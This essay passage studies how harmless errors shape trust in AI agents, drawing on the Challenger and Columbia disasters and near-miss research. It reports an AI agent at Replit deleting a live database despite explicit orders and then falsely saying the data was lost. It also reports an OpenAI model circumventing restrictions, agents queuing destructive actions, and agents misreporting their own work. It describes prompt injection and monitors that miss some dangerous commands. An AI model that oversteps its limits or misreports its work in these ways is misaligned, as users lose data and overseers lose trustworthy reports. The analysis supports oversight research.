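Differences in harm alone can't explain the opposite predictions, since neither the near misses nor the practice forecasts did any harm. One difference is whether anyone made a mistake. When a hurricane turns away, nobody has made one, so the near miss gives people no reason to doubt anyone's competence. But when an agent harmlessly deletes the wrong table, the user sees evidence of incompetence along with the good outcome.

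People also need an alternative before they stop delegating. In the studies of algorithm aversion, participants could bet on themselves or another person at no extra cost, so a slight preference was enough. Buying flood insurance or evacuating takes money or effort, which gives people a reason to believe they don't need to do it. Taking a task back from an agent means doing it by hand, and checking the agent's work takes time, so a busy user is in this respect more like a homeowner considering flood insurance than a student placing a bet.

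People are probably more likely to keep using an AI agent if they can fix its errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people were more likely to keep using an algorithm when they had slight control over it. In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants lost less trust when they overrode a wrong recommendation than when they followed it. But neither experiment involved undoing an action that had already taken effect.

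No experiment has varied these conditions together, so any prediction about agents is an inference from separate studies. Users are most likely to be reassured when they learn of the error mainly through its good outcome, can't easily imagine serious harm, and then see the agent do more work correctly. They should be more reassured if the error is easy to repair or they have no convenient alternative to the agent. Users are most likely to delegate less when the mistake is blatant, the harm it could have done is severe and easy to picture, and the error is the last thing they see before deciding what to delegate next. They are also more likely to delegate less if they trust themselves to do the job.

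If the shop's developer learns from a log that the agent deleted an abandoned table last week and has worked well since, she will probably keep delegating and may feel safer. If she watches the live order table disappear, she may do the next clean-up herself, even though she restored every order by the end of the afternoon. The hardest case to predict is a blatant error that she undoes with one command, because the obvious mistake discourages her from delegating while the easy repair encourages her to continue.

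## What happens when harmless errors keep repeating?

If the shop's agent deletes the wrong table every month without doing any damage, the developer may come to see these deletions as a normal part of using it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of change the normalization of deviance. She described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched a space shuttle in January 1986 although its engineers knew that seals on the booster rockets were not working as designed.

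### The seals on Challenger

Each space shuttle booster was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers expected that the gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that the gas had eroded a ring. Tests suggested that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal, so the engineers accepted the erosion and the flights continued.

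Vaughan found that the same sequence repeated for years. A sign of danger appeared, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials declared the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return became evidence for the next review. In 1985, gas got past a primary ring and damaged the backup ring. By then, engineers were comparing new damage with the damage they had already accepted, rather than with the original expectation of no damage.

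On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings in the booster joints, and they advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. Their advice contradicted their company's earlier findings that the joints were an acceptable risk, and their temperature data were incomplete. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. A joint failed the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

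Vaughan argues that people mostly followed the official procedures for accepting risk, and that through those procedures they gradually came to expect a fault that had at first surprised them. She rejects the explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule.

Normalization differs from misreading a single near miss because it changes people's standards, so an event that would once have alarmed them no longer does. A homeowner who skips flood insurance because the last storm turned away has underestimated a danger, but water in the house would still alarm her. An organization also writes the new standard into its records, and people who never saw the first warning inherit it.

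### Foam strikes before Columbia

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 followed a similar course. NASA's design rules prohibited the external fuel tank from shedding debris that could damage the shuttle. Debris damaged the heat-protecting tiles on the first flight, in 1981, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that insulating foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the flights with usable images. Crews kept returning safely, technicians replaced the damaged tiles, and over the years NASA came to treat foam mainly as a maintenance problem that took up time between flights.

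In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off a ramp on the left side of the tank and dented part of a booster. Managers did not classify the event as one they had to resolve before flying again, and the next shuttle flew before engineers had finished studying it. In January 2003, foam from the same ramp hit Columbia's left wing shortly after launch. Some engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers, who thought of foam as a repair issue, did not pursue them. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. The study of US airlines found that organizations tend to learn from near misses that involve recognized dangers, and reclassifying foam had taken it out of that group.

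The safe returns were evidence that foam loss was harmless, but only weak evidence. Investigators eventually identified six earlier flights on which foam had come off that ramp. Under the probability model used earlier for the shop's safeguard, someone who starts with no idea how dangerous such a loss is, and then sees six harmless ones, should estimate a 1 in 8 chance that the next will be disastrous. The sixth safe return would have lowered that estimate only from 1 in 7 to 1 in 8. Engineers knew much more about foam than this, but any confidence that the risk was below 1 in 8 had to come from that other knowledge.

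### Rehberger's argument about AI

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, argues in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), on his blog Embrace The Red, that the AI industry risks repeating the failures that led to the Challenger disaster. He applies Vaughan's term to gradual over-reliance on language model output, especially in agents. A main concern is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Rehberger thinks companies mistake the absence of successful attacks for good security, and then skip precautions such as isolating the agent, limiting its access or having a person supervise it.

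Rehberger points out that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publicly acknowledge that their products are vulnerable to problems such as prompt injection and data leaks, but release them anyway. His claim that these companies have relaxed their standards because nothing bad has happened is an inference. To establish it as Vaughan did for NASA, he would need an earlier, stricter standard, a series of departures from it, and records in which people cite the lack of harm as a reason to accept the next departure. A company that warns of a risk when it releases a product may have decided from the start that the risk was worth taking, perhaps because its competitors were taking it too.

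In a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison welcomes the argument and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before a headline-grabbing case causes real economic harm. He says normalization happens when organizations get away with ignoring safety protocols. This description is looser than Vaughan's account, in which NASA's staff went through the protocols every time.

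Prompt injection also differs from foam in a way that strengthens Rehberger's warning. Foam is about as likely to hit the wing on one flight as on another, so past flights help predict the next. Attackers, however, can wait until agents control enough money or data to be worth attacking, so a year with few attacks is weak evidence that the next will be similar.

### How supervision changes with experience

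If users of agents are relaxing their standards, it should be visible in their settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers the best public data on this. By default, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

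Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method, from checking each step in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

On this reading, people have learned how to supervise, and more automatic approval does not mean less care. The figures on interruptions only partly support this. New users who approve every step can stop an error by refusing permission, so their lower rate of interruptions doesn't show that they are less watchful. An agent that works unchecked also has more chances to do something worth interrupting. And many interruptions have little to do with safety. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, the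 most common was that the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

Better models could also justify more approval, since a user's 750th session may involve a newer model than the tenth. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the top 0.1% of turns, grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models are not the only cause, and also mentions growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. It notes that these longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January.

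The comparison may also reflect which users reach 750 sessions. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the analysis appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Suppose that a fifth of new users always approve automatically and the rest never do. If the automatic approvers were 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, the share of automatic approval would double, from 20% to 40%, without anyone changing their behavior. Such a difference is plausible, because people who don't stop to approve each step can fit in more sessions.

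Complacency would produce the same curve. After 750 sessions without serious harm, a user may feel sure that the agent is safe. But if conditions stayed the same throughout, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate of serious harm above about 1 in 250 sessions. At five sessions a day, that rate would mean serious harm about every 50 days.

The published figures can't separate these explanations because they don't link a user's approvals to the errors that preceded them. Following the same people over time would address selection. To detect normalization, researchers would also need to check whether users loosen their settings after a harmless error, and whether they then react less to the next error of the same kind.

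### Approving without looking

A later experiment comes closer to measuring complacency. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all the requests may be safe. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do read some of what they see.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

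The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that a long run of harmless requests wears down attention. But the testers had mostly seen ordinary requests, not a series of errors that ended well, so boredom or fatigue would explain the result without any change in what they considered safe. The people who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects.

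Changes in users' settings look more like a shift in standards, because they last beyond the session. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic considers almost all of these rules broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. This is the kind of drift Rehberger describes, but the figures do not show why people made the change. Many may simply have found the requests annoying.

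Anthropic responded by changing the standard. From August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans start in "auto mode," in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. If people were catching only 13.6%, they had already given up most of the protection that approval was meant to provide, and the new default protects them better. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since agents that stop less often get more work done. Willison agrees that asking people to approve everything doesn't work, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

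Anthropic also describes three errors that auto mode caught inside the company. In one, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The company lists these as incidents that auto mode prevented, which is a resilient reading. But in the same incidents, an agent tried to do things during ordinary work that would have caused serious damage. After a run of such catches, users could decide they no longer need to check what the agent does. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

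### The Replit deletion and the months after it

Unlike usage statistics, individual cases can show what people change after an error. The best documented case began in July 2025, when an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin was on the ninth day of a public experiment in building an app by giving the agent instructions in plain language. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and Lemkin had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything.

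The agent falsely told Lemkin that the deletion was permanent. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* that Lemkin recovered the data himself. Fast Company, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery. Either way, the data survived because Replit had a safeguard for this purpose. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback feature that also covered database changes.

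The deletion counts here as a reverted error. The recovery still depended partly on chance, because the backup could help only someone who knew about it or doubted the agent. SaaStr writes that the agent's false statement nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Nolan that he would challenge such a claim next time.

On July 18, Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again. By July 22, he was using it again, according to *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025). He explained that other platforms would not be much better and that he now knew Replit best. Neither reason implies that he had come to see the agent as safe. He had no convenient alternative, which is one condition under which people can be expected to keep delegating after an error.

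Lemkin then delegated much more. In the days after the deletion, SaaStr advised companies to use such tools for prototypes and non-critical applications. By late 2025, according to SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025), Lemkin had built more than 10 apps for real users, who had used them over 750,000 times, and he described the agent as part of his team. He blamed the first failure on an overly complex app and an agent that was too immature.

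At the same time, Lemkin changed how he worked. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* advises readers to test everything themselves and never rely on an agent's claim that something works. It also advises them to store as little personal data as possible, build simpler apps in separate parts, and expect to roll back the agent's work at least once a day during active development. Like the survey participants who adopted new checks after a failure, Lemkin seems to have responded to the error by supervising the agent differently rather than by giving it up.

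His account is not neutral, because he presented his later results at Replit and the company features him in a customer story, *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*. People who gave up on agents after a similar deletion have less reason to publish what they did next. Frequent rollbacks can be a sign that a user is supervising the agent closely, or that the user has come to regard daily errors as normal because they are easy to undo.

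Replit treated the deletion as a warning about its design. Lemkin had not realized that the test and live versions of the app shared one database. Within 72 hours, the company announced that it would separate the two, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. In Replit's later documentation, *Development and production* describes the separation, and *Data recovery* describes a way to return a live database to an earlier point in time. These changes remove a cause of the error and don't depend on the agent obeying instructions.

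Two months after the deletion, Replit also let users delegate more to its agent. Its list of product changes, *September 19, 2025* (2025), introduces four levels of autonomy, the highest of which is "completely autonomous planning." As the probability model showed, giving an agent more freedom after repairing a known weakness can be reasonable, but only for the kinds of error the repair covers.

The repair also protected only Replit's customers. Nine months after Lemkin's well-publicized loss, the similar deletion at PocketOS did real harm. NASA at least kept records of its foam strikes in one place. There is no widely used system for reporting near misses with AI, so firms may never learn from a harmless deletion at another company.

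### OpenAI's pause in 2026

An organization can also interrupt the process Vaughan described by refusing to accept the first departures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example. The company had given some staff monitored access to a new model that could work on its own for very long periods, and the model sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior, and the company paused internal access.

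OpenAI then turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of steps, because the sequence can break a rule even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

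NASA's engineers had also investigated each departure, but after the early O-ring damage, the reviews produced reasons why the existing joint was good enough. OpenAI changed the model and its supervision after its review, then tested those changes on the original failures. Pausing was also easier for OpenAI, because the trial was limited and internal, and no outside customers were waiting for the model.

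All the evidence for this case, including the judgment of what counts as low severity, comes from OpenAI. The company says it has seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, which is a short record for a model that can work for days or weeks at a time. It also says the first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious and that it is now adjusting them to interrupt users less often without weakening them. Normalization could begin with those adjustments, because each week without a serious incident will make the remaining interruptions look less necessary. OpenAI can guard against this by rerunning the original failures after each adjustment, so that it judges the new settings against the behavior that caused the pause rather than the latest uneventful week.

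## Which descriptions make people treat a harmless error as a warning?

OpenAI can rerun its model's old failures because it controls the model. Most people who use an agent have only a log, a summary or a colleague's account of an error, and two accurate accounts of the same error can leave them with opposite impressions. Near-miss researchers have used hazards involving hurricanes, cruises and oil wells to study how such differences in description affect the precautions people take. They have also looked for ways to make people notice near misses.

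### Disasters that almost happened

Tinsley and colleagues' 2012 experiments covered three settings: households facing evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of later threats and took more risk, such as by skipping precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged them to protect themselves. The pattern held in all three settings and among people with different levels of actual expertise in the hazard. Experienced programmers may therefore be no better than beginners at resisting a reassuring description of an agent's error, though the experiments did not test judgments about software.

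Of the three settings, drilling is the most similar to an AI agent. A household can't control a storm's path, but a drilling company chooses its equipment and procedures, much as a developer chooses an agent's login and backup schedule. With both drilling and agents, a near miss can reveal a fault that someone can fix.

Countering the near-miss effect may still leave people less careful than they should be. In the hurricane experiment described earlier, a conspicuous negative detail seems to have kept people from being falsely reassured, but the result doesn't show that it made them more cautious than people given no history.

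After a hurricane turns away, people may only need to return to their earlier level of caution, because the near miss is little evidence about the next storm. But an agent's error is usually evidence against the agent. In the probability model, a lucky error by the new agent raised expected harm from 1.0% to 1.9% per task. A description that only cancelled the reassurance would leave the developer acting as if expected harm were still 1.0%, about half the correct figure.

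Dillon gives two slightly different explanations for the effect of a negative detail. A description can highlight harm that the event could have caused, or it can mention harm that actually occurred, which people associate with vulnerability. Someone reporting an agent's error can't invent damage, but they can often mention minor problems it caused. At the shop, the developer spent an afternoon on the repair and had to re-enter two orders by hand. A report that leaves this out makes the error look less harmful than it was.

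Warnings can also describe the hazard instead of the earlier escape. Dillon and Tinsley's second experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* tested whether messages about the hazard's risk could offset the influence of a near miss. In her later essay, Dillon doubts that facts alone are enough, because people with different near-miss experiences evaluate the same costs and probabilities differently. She thinks the narrative around the facts also matters, and that people reassured by a near miss may need extra information about possible harm. For the shop, this would mean giving the developer both the agent's error rate and an account of the harm the last error could have caused.

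### Readers who already have an interpretation

Readers may bring their own interpretation to a report, even when it suggests one. In *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) started from the premise that organizations change their policies after visible disasters, as the United States did after the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, but may learn less from events that fall short of disaster. They examined how people come to see an event as a sign of resilience or vulnerability, and how this affects their perception of risk and their preparations. They found the same two effects as the 2012 experiments.

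Studies that randomly assign people a description of a near miss give stronger evidence that the description affects behavior than studies that record how people interpret the near miss themselves. An anxious person may be more likely both to see vulnerability in a near miss and to prepare for the next threat. If so, changing the description would not necessarily change how they prepare. The same caution would apply to a survey that found that users who remembered an agent's error as a close call supervised agents more carefully.

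After a real near miss, people can feel safer and still plan more precautions. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* compares residents' answers before and after a fire. Their perception of risk fell significantly, but they became more likely to say they would take nine different precautions. The researchers describe the fire as both a "let-down" and a "wake-up call" for the same community.

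This fits poorly with the view that near misses make people careless by lowering perceived risk. But the residents may have had good reasons for both reactions. A fire can burn off the vegetation that would have fed the next one, which lowers the danger, and it can show people which precautions protect a house. The residents also only said they intended to take the nine precautions, and some may not have done so. The result is another reason to record what users change after an agent's error, since a developer who says she feels safer may still be about to restrict the login.

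When several people share an agent, they may interpret the same error differently. Dillon notes that people's precautions against natural hazards depend partly on what their neighbors do. She leaves to future research which interpretation would dominate if some people in a group had experienced a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. In a software team, the person who restored the table might remember how well the backup worked, while the person who had to call customers might remember how close the shop came to losing their orders. A single written report would let both start from the same facts.

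Some evidence suggests that people also misjudge the danger of minor incidents with automation. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) uses videos of real safety-critical but non-fatal incidents, and reports a potential difference between the risk drivers perceived and the actual risk. The researchers suggest that this difference might explain some inappropriate behavior by drivers. They did not test whether describing an incident differently would reduce it.

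### Two true reports about the deleted table

Suppose that customers of the online shop placed 58 orders between noon on the day before the accident and 11:40 on the day itself. The developer can count them in the restored table. She could then write this report:

> At 12:40 p.m., the agent deleted the live table of customer orders. The developer restored it from the noon backup and re-entered the two orders placed since then. No orders are missing.

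Or she could change the last sentence:

> At 12:40 p.m., the agent deleted the live table of customer orders. The developer restored it from the noon backup and re-entered the two orders placed since then. If the agent had deleted the table an hour earlier, the newest backup would have lacked 58 orders.

Both reports are true. If the results from hurricanes and oil wells carry over to AI agents, readers of the first report will tend to see the deletion as a disaster that did not occur, and readers of the second will tend to see it as one that almost happened. The second group should then be more likely to restrict the agent's login or ask for more frequent backups. This prediction needs to be tested with people who use agents.

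The second report also contains more information. A reader who didn't know how often the shop backs up its data learns that the recovery depended on the time of day, which is a good reason to worry more. If a reader already knew the schedule, she could have worked this out from the first report, so any stronger reaction to the second comes from how it directs her attention. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling all participants the backup schedule in advance.

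Choosing an hour earlier can be criticized because it is close to the worst case. At 11:40, the newest backup would have been nearly 24 hours old, about twice its average age. But almost any other time of day would also have been worse than 12:40. A fair report could give the average along with the example. It should also say that the backup would have "lacked" 58 orders, not that the shop would have "lost" them, because the developer rebuilt two orders by hand and might have rebuilt some of the others.

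The two sample reports also differ in their use of loss language, which could affect readers. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (Rosoff, Cui and John, 2013), which Dillon and Tinsley cite, is the closest parallel in software. In its experiments on computer security choices, the effect of recalling a near miss depended on whether the wording was about gains or losses. A report can describe the same luck either way. "An hour earlier, the newest backup would have lacked 58 orders" describes a possible loss, while "Because the agent ran after noon, the backup included 58 more orders" describes a gain. The second version mentions the danger only indirectly, and a hurried reader could easily take it as good news. A study that compared only the two sample reports could not show whether people were reacting to the close call or to the language of loss.

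A method used in research on storm warnings could test the parts of an error description separately. In *Is storm surge scary?*, Morss (2018) surveyed 1,716 residents of US coastal areas affected by Hurricane Sandy. Each person received a random combination of messages about an imaginary hurricane, some describing the hazard, some its impact, and some meant to arouse fear. For an AI agent's error, the hazard message might be that the agent's login opens the live database, the impact message that staff would have had to reconstruct 58 orders, and the fear message that the shop could have gone out of business. Showing people random combinations of these messages would test whether the fear message adds anything to the other two. If it doesn't, a reporter can leave it out, which would be useful because it is also the hardest to verify.

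The sample reports describe a reverted error, but a writer has a similar choice of words for caught and lucky errors. The last case in the table again assumes that 20% of the shop's tables are in use.

| What happened | A reassuring true statement | A true statement that suggests a warning |
|---|---|---|
| The live database refused the agent's command | The permission check worked as intended | The agent tried to delete a live table during a routine job |
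| The developer happened to look at the screen and canceled the command | The developer stopped the command in time | No automatic check would have stopped it |
| The agent deleted a table that nobody uses | The deletion affected no data in use | Of the 50 tables the agent can delete, 10 are in use |

A warning after the refused command should be about the agent, because the permission check will probably work next time too. Writing that "only a permission check prevented disaster" would make the shop's protection sound like luck. In the other two cases luck did prevent the harm, so the setup has a fault for the report to identify. A good description of a near miss therefore has to say whether a safeguard or a coincidence prevented the harm, which takes more knowledge of the system than describing the outcome does.

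### Messages that come before the error

Careful wording in an incident report doesn't help if nobody recognizes the incident, and lucky errors in particular can pass as ordinary successes. Robin Dillon, Peter Madsen, Edward Rogers (then chief knowledge officer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center) and colleagues studied this problem in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*. They expected people in organizations that emphasize safety to pay more attention to the process behind an apparently successful result.

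*What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) examined a database of anomalies during unmanned NASA missions, which covered 1989 to 2010 according to the engineering magazine Design World. People reported near misses at a higher rate when NASA put more emphasis on safety and when the project had more at stake. Each factor had an independent effect, and the two also interacted.

Reporting rates are an imperfect measure of whether people recognize near misses. An important mission may have more staff looking for faults or stricter rules about paperwork, and either could increase reports without changing how anyone interprets a near miss. The researchers therefore followed up with laboratory experiments, which confirmed that a safety climate and high stakes each made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. Staffing is less likely to explain experimental results,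 because all participants can judge the same event.

*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three more studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Subtle cues that promoted a sense of accountability, the significance of the project or an aversion to risk made both groups examine near misses more critically. That a small cue could change the judgment of people at NASA is encouraging, because in 2008 they had rated lucky managers about as kindly as students did. However, psychologists have had trouble reproducing the effects of subtle cues in other research, and this evidence too comes from Dillon, Tinsley and their collaborators.

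Unlike the two sample reports, these messages don't require knowledge of a particular error, so they could help with errors that nobody has written up. Before the next clean-up, the shop's owner might remind the developer that she is responsible for what the agent does to the order table, and that the table is the business's only record of what customers have paid for. No one has tested whether this reminder would make the developer look more closely at agent work that appears successful.

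Design World quotes Madsen as saying that talking about safety is not enough, because employees notice what managers actually value. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that NASA's goals of cost, schedule and safety conflicted, and that NASA put the first two ahead of safety. A company that asks its programmers to check agents carefully, but judges them by how many tasks their agents finish, would create the same conflict.

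Some advice for organizations combines both approaches. NC State's summary of a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article on near misses recommends, among other things, tracking deviations from the norm, acting out worst-case scenarios and rewarding people who take responsibility for mistakes. Acting out a worst case can give a team the kind of information in the second sample report before any error occurs. Rewards for admitting mistakes matter because the person who writes the report may also have caused the problem. The shop's developer gave the agent its login, so she has a reason to stop at "No orders are missing" unless the owner welcomes an honest account.

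### The cost of too many warnings

Almost any error looks alarming if its description mentions something worse that could have happened. An agent that gives a temporary file the wrong name might have overwritten a contract if it had instead chosen the name of a contract in the same folder. If every report included such possibilities, developers would spend their time on very unlikely dangers.

A developer can decide whether to follow up on an error by comparing the time that takes with the damage it is likely to prevent. Suppose a follow-up takes 30 minutes and removes 80% of the danger. If the agent's login has a 10% chance of leading to another deletion within a year, and repairing the deletion would take 10 hours on average, the expected repair time is one hour. The follow-up would save 48 minutes of that, so it is worth doing. If the misnamed file has a 50% chance of recurring and takes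 two minutes to fix, the expected repair time is only one minute, so the shop should skip the follow-up. It should still include the error in a monthly total to track how often the agent errs.

Frequent warnings may also lose their effect. Suppose the agent makes 40 harmless errors a month, two of which reveal a serious danger. If the developer gets a warning about all 40 and has time to read one in five carefully, she will on average study 0.4 of the two that matter. If instead a filter passes on only errors that reveal a serious danger, but misses a quarter of them, and she carefully reads 90% of those she receives, she will on average study 1.35 of the two. The filter is better than warning about everything unless she would carefully read more than about two-thirds of the 40 warnings.

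How quickly people stop paying attention is therefore crucial, but research on weather warnings gives no clear answer. Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022) describe mixed results on whether false tornado alarms make people complacent. Lindell and colleagues (2016) found that false alarms had no effect on whether people intended to take shelter, while Trainor and colleagues (2015) did find an association with the local false alarm rate. Most of these studies are experiments and surveys that question people only once, so they provide little evidence of how one person's attention changes over months.

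Anthropic's experiment, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, is closer to how people use agents. But the testers were responding to permission requests and had to decide each time whether to let the agent continue. Incident reports arrive after the event and usually less often than permission requests, so people may keep paying attention to them for longer. Attention could also fade faster, because a reader can ignore a report without holding up the agent.

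A report about a harmless error also differs from a false tornado alarm because the error really happened. Readers may still remember the report as a false alarm if a quiet month follows, especially if the report predicted harm. The second sample report avoids this problem because it describes what the error would have done an hour earlier and makes no prediction.

A warning can also alarm the developer so much that she stops using the agent and cleans the database by hand. If she makes a harmful mistake on 3% of the jobs she does herself, she would be better off with the agent, even after its lucky error has raised expected harm to 1.9%. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that this is a realistic danger, because participants abandoned a model they had seen outperform them. A report can reduce the danger by naming a specific problem to fix, such as "The agent's login still opens both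 databases," so that a worried reader has an alternative to giving up on the agent.

### When the agent writes the report

For many tasks, the first account of an error comes from the agent that made it. These accounts are not always reliable, and Mittal and colleagues collected cases of misreporting. An agent can also mislead its user without stating anything false. For example, "I restored the orders table and finished the clean-up" might be true and still make a near miss sound like a job well done.

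Instructing agents to emphasize danger would not solve the problem, because their reports can also overstate the harm. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that his data was permanently lost. A description can make people appropriately cautious only after someone has established what happened and whether it can still be undone.

The shop could have an ordinary program, instead of the agent, collect some of the facts for the report. The program can copy the time of the deletion from the database log, look up the age of the newest backup, count the orders that an older backup would have lacked, and list the other tables that the agent's login could have deleted. The report would then include the same facts whether the agent's own summary was reassuring or alarming, as long as the agent had no permission to change the log.

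The program would still be unable to identify which facts matter. It could report that a deleted table had no backup, but the log would not show that the shop had stopped using the table two years earlier, or that the developer was at her screen only because a meeting had ended early. People who know the system have to supply this context, and they are likely to remember it better on the day of the error than after months without problems.
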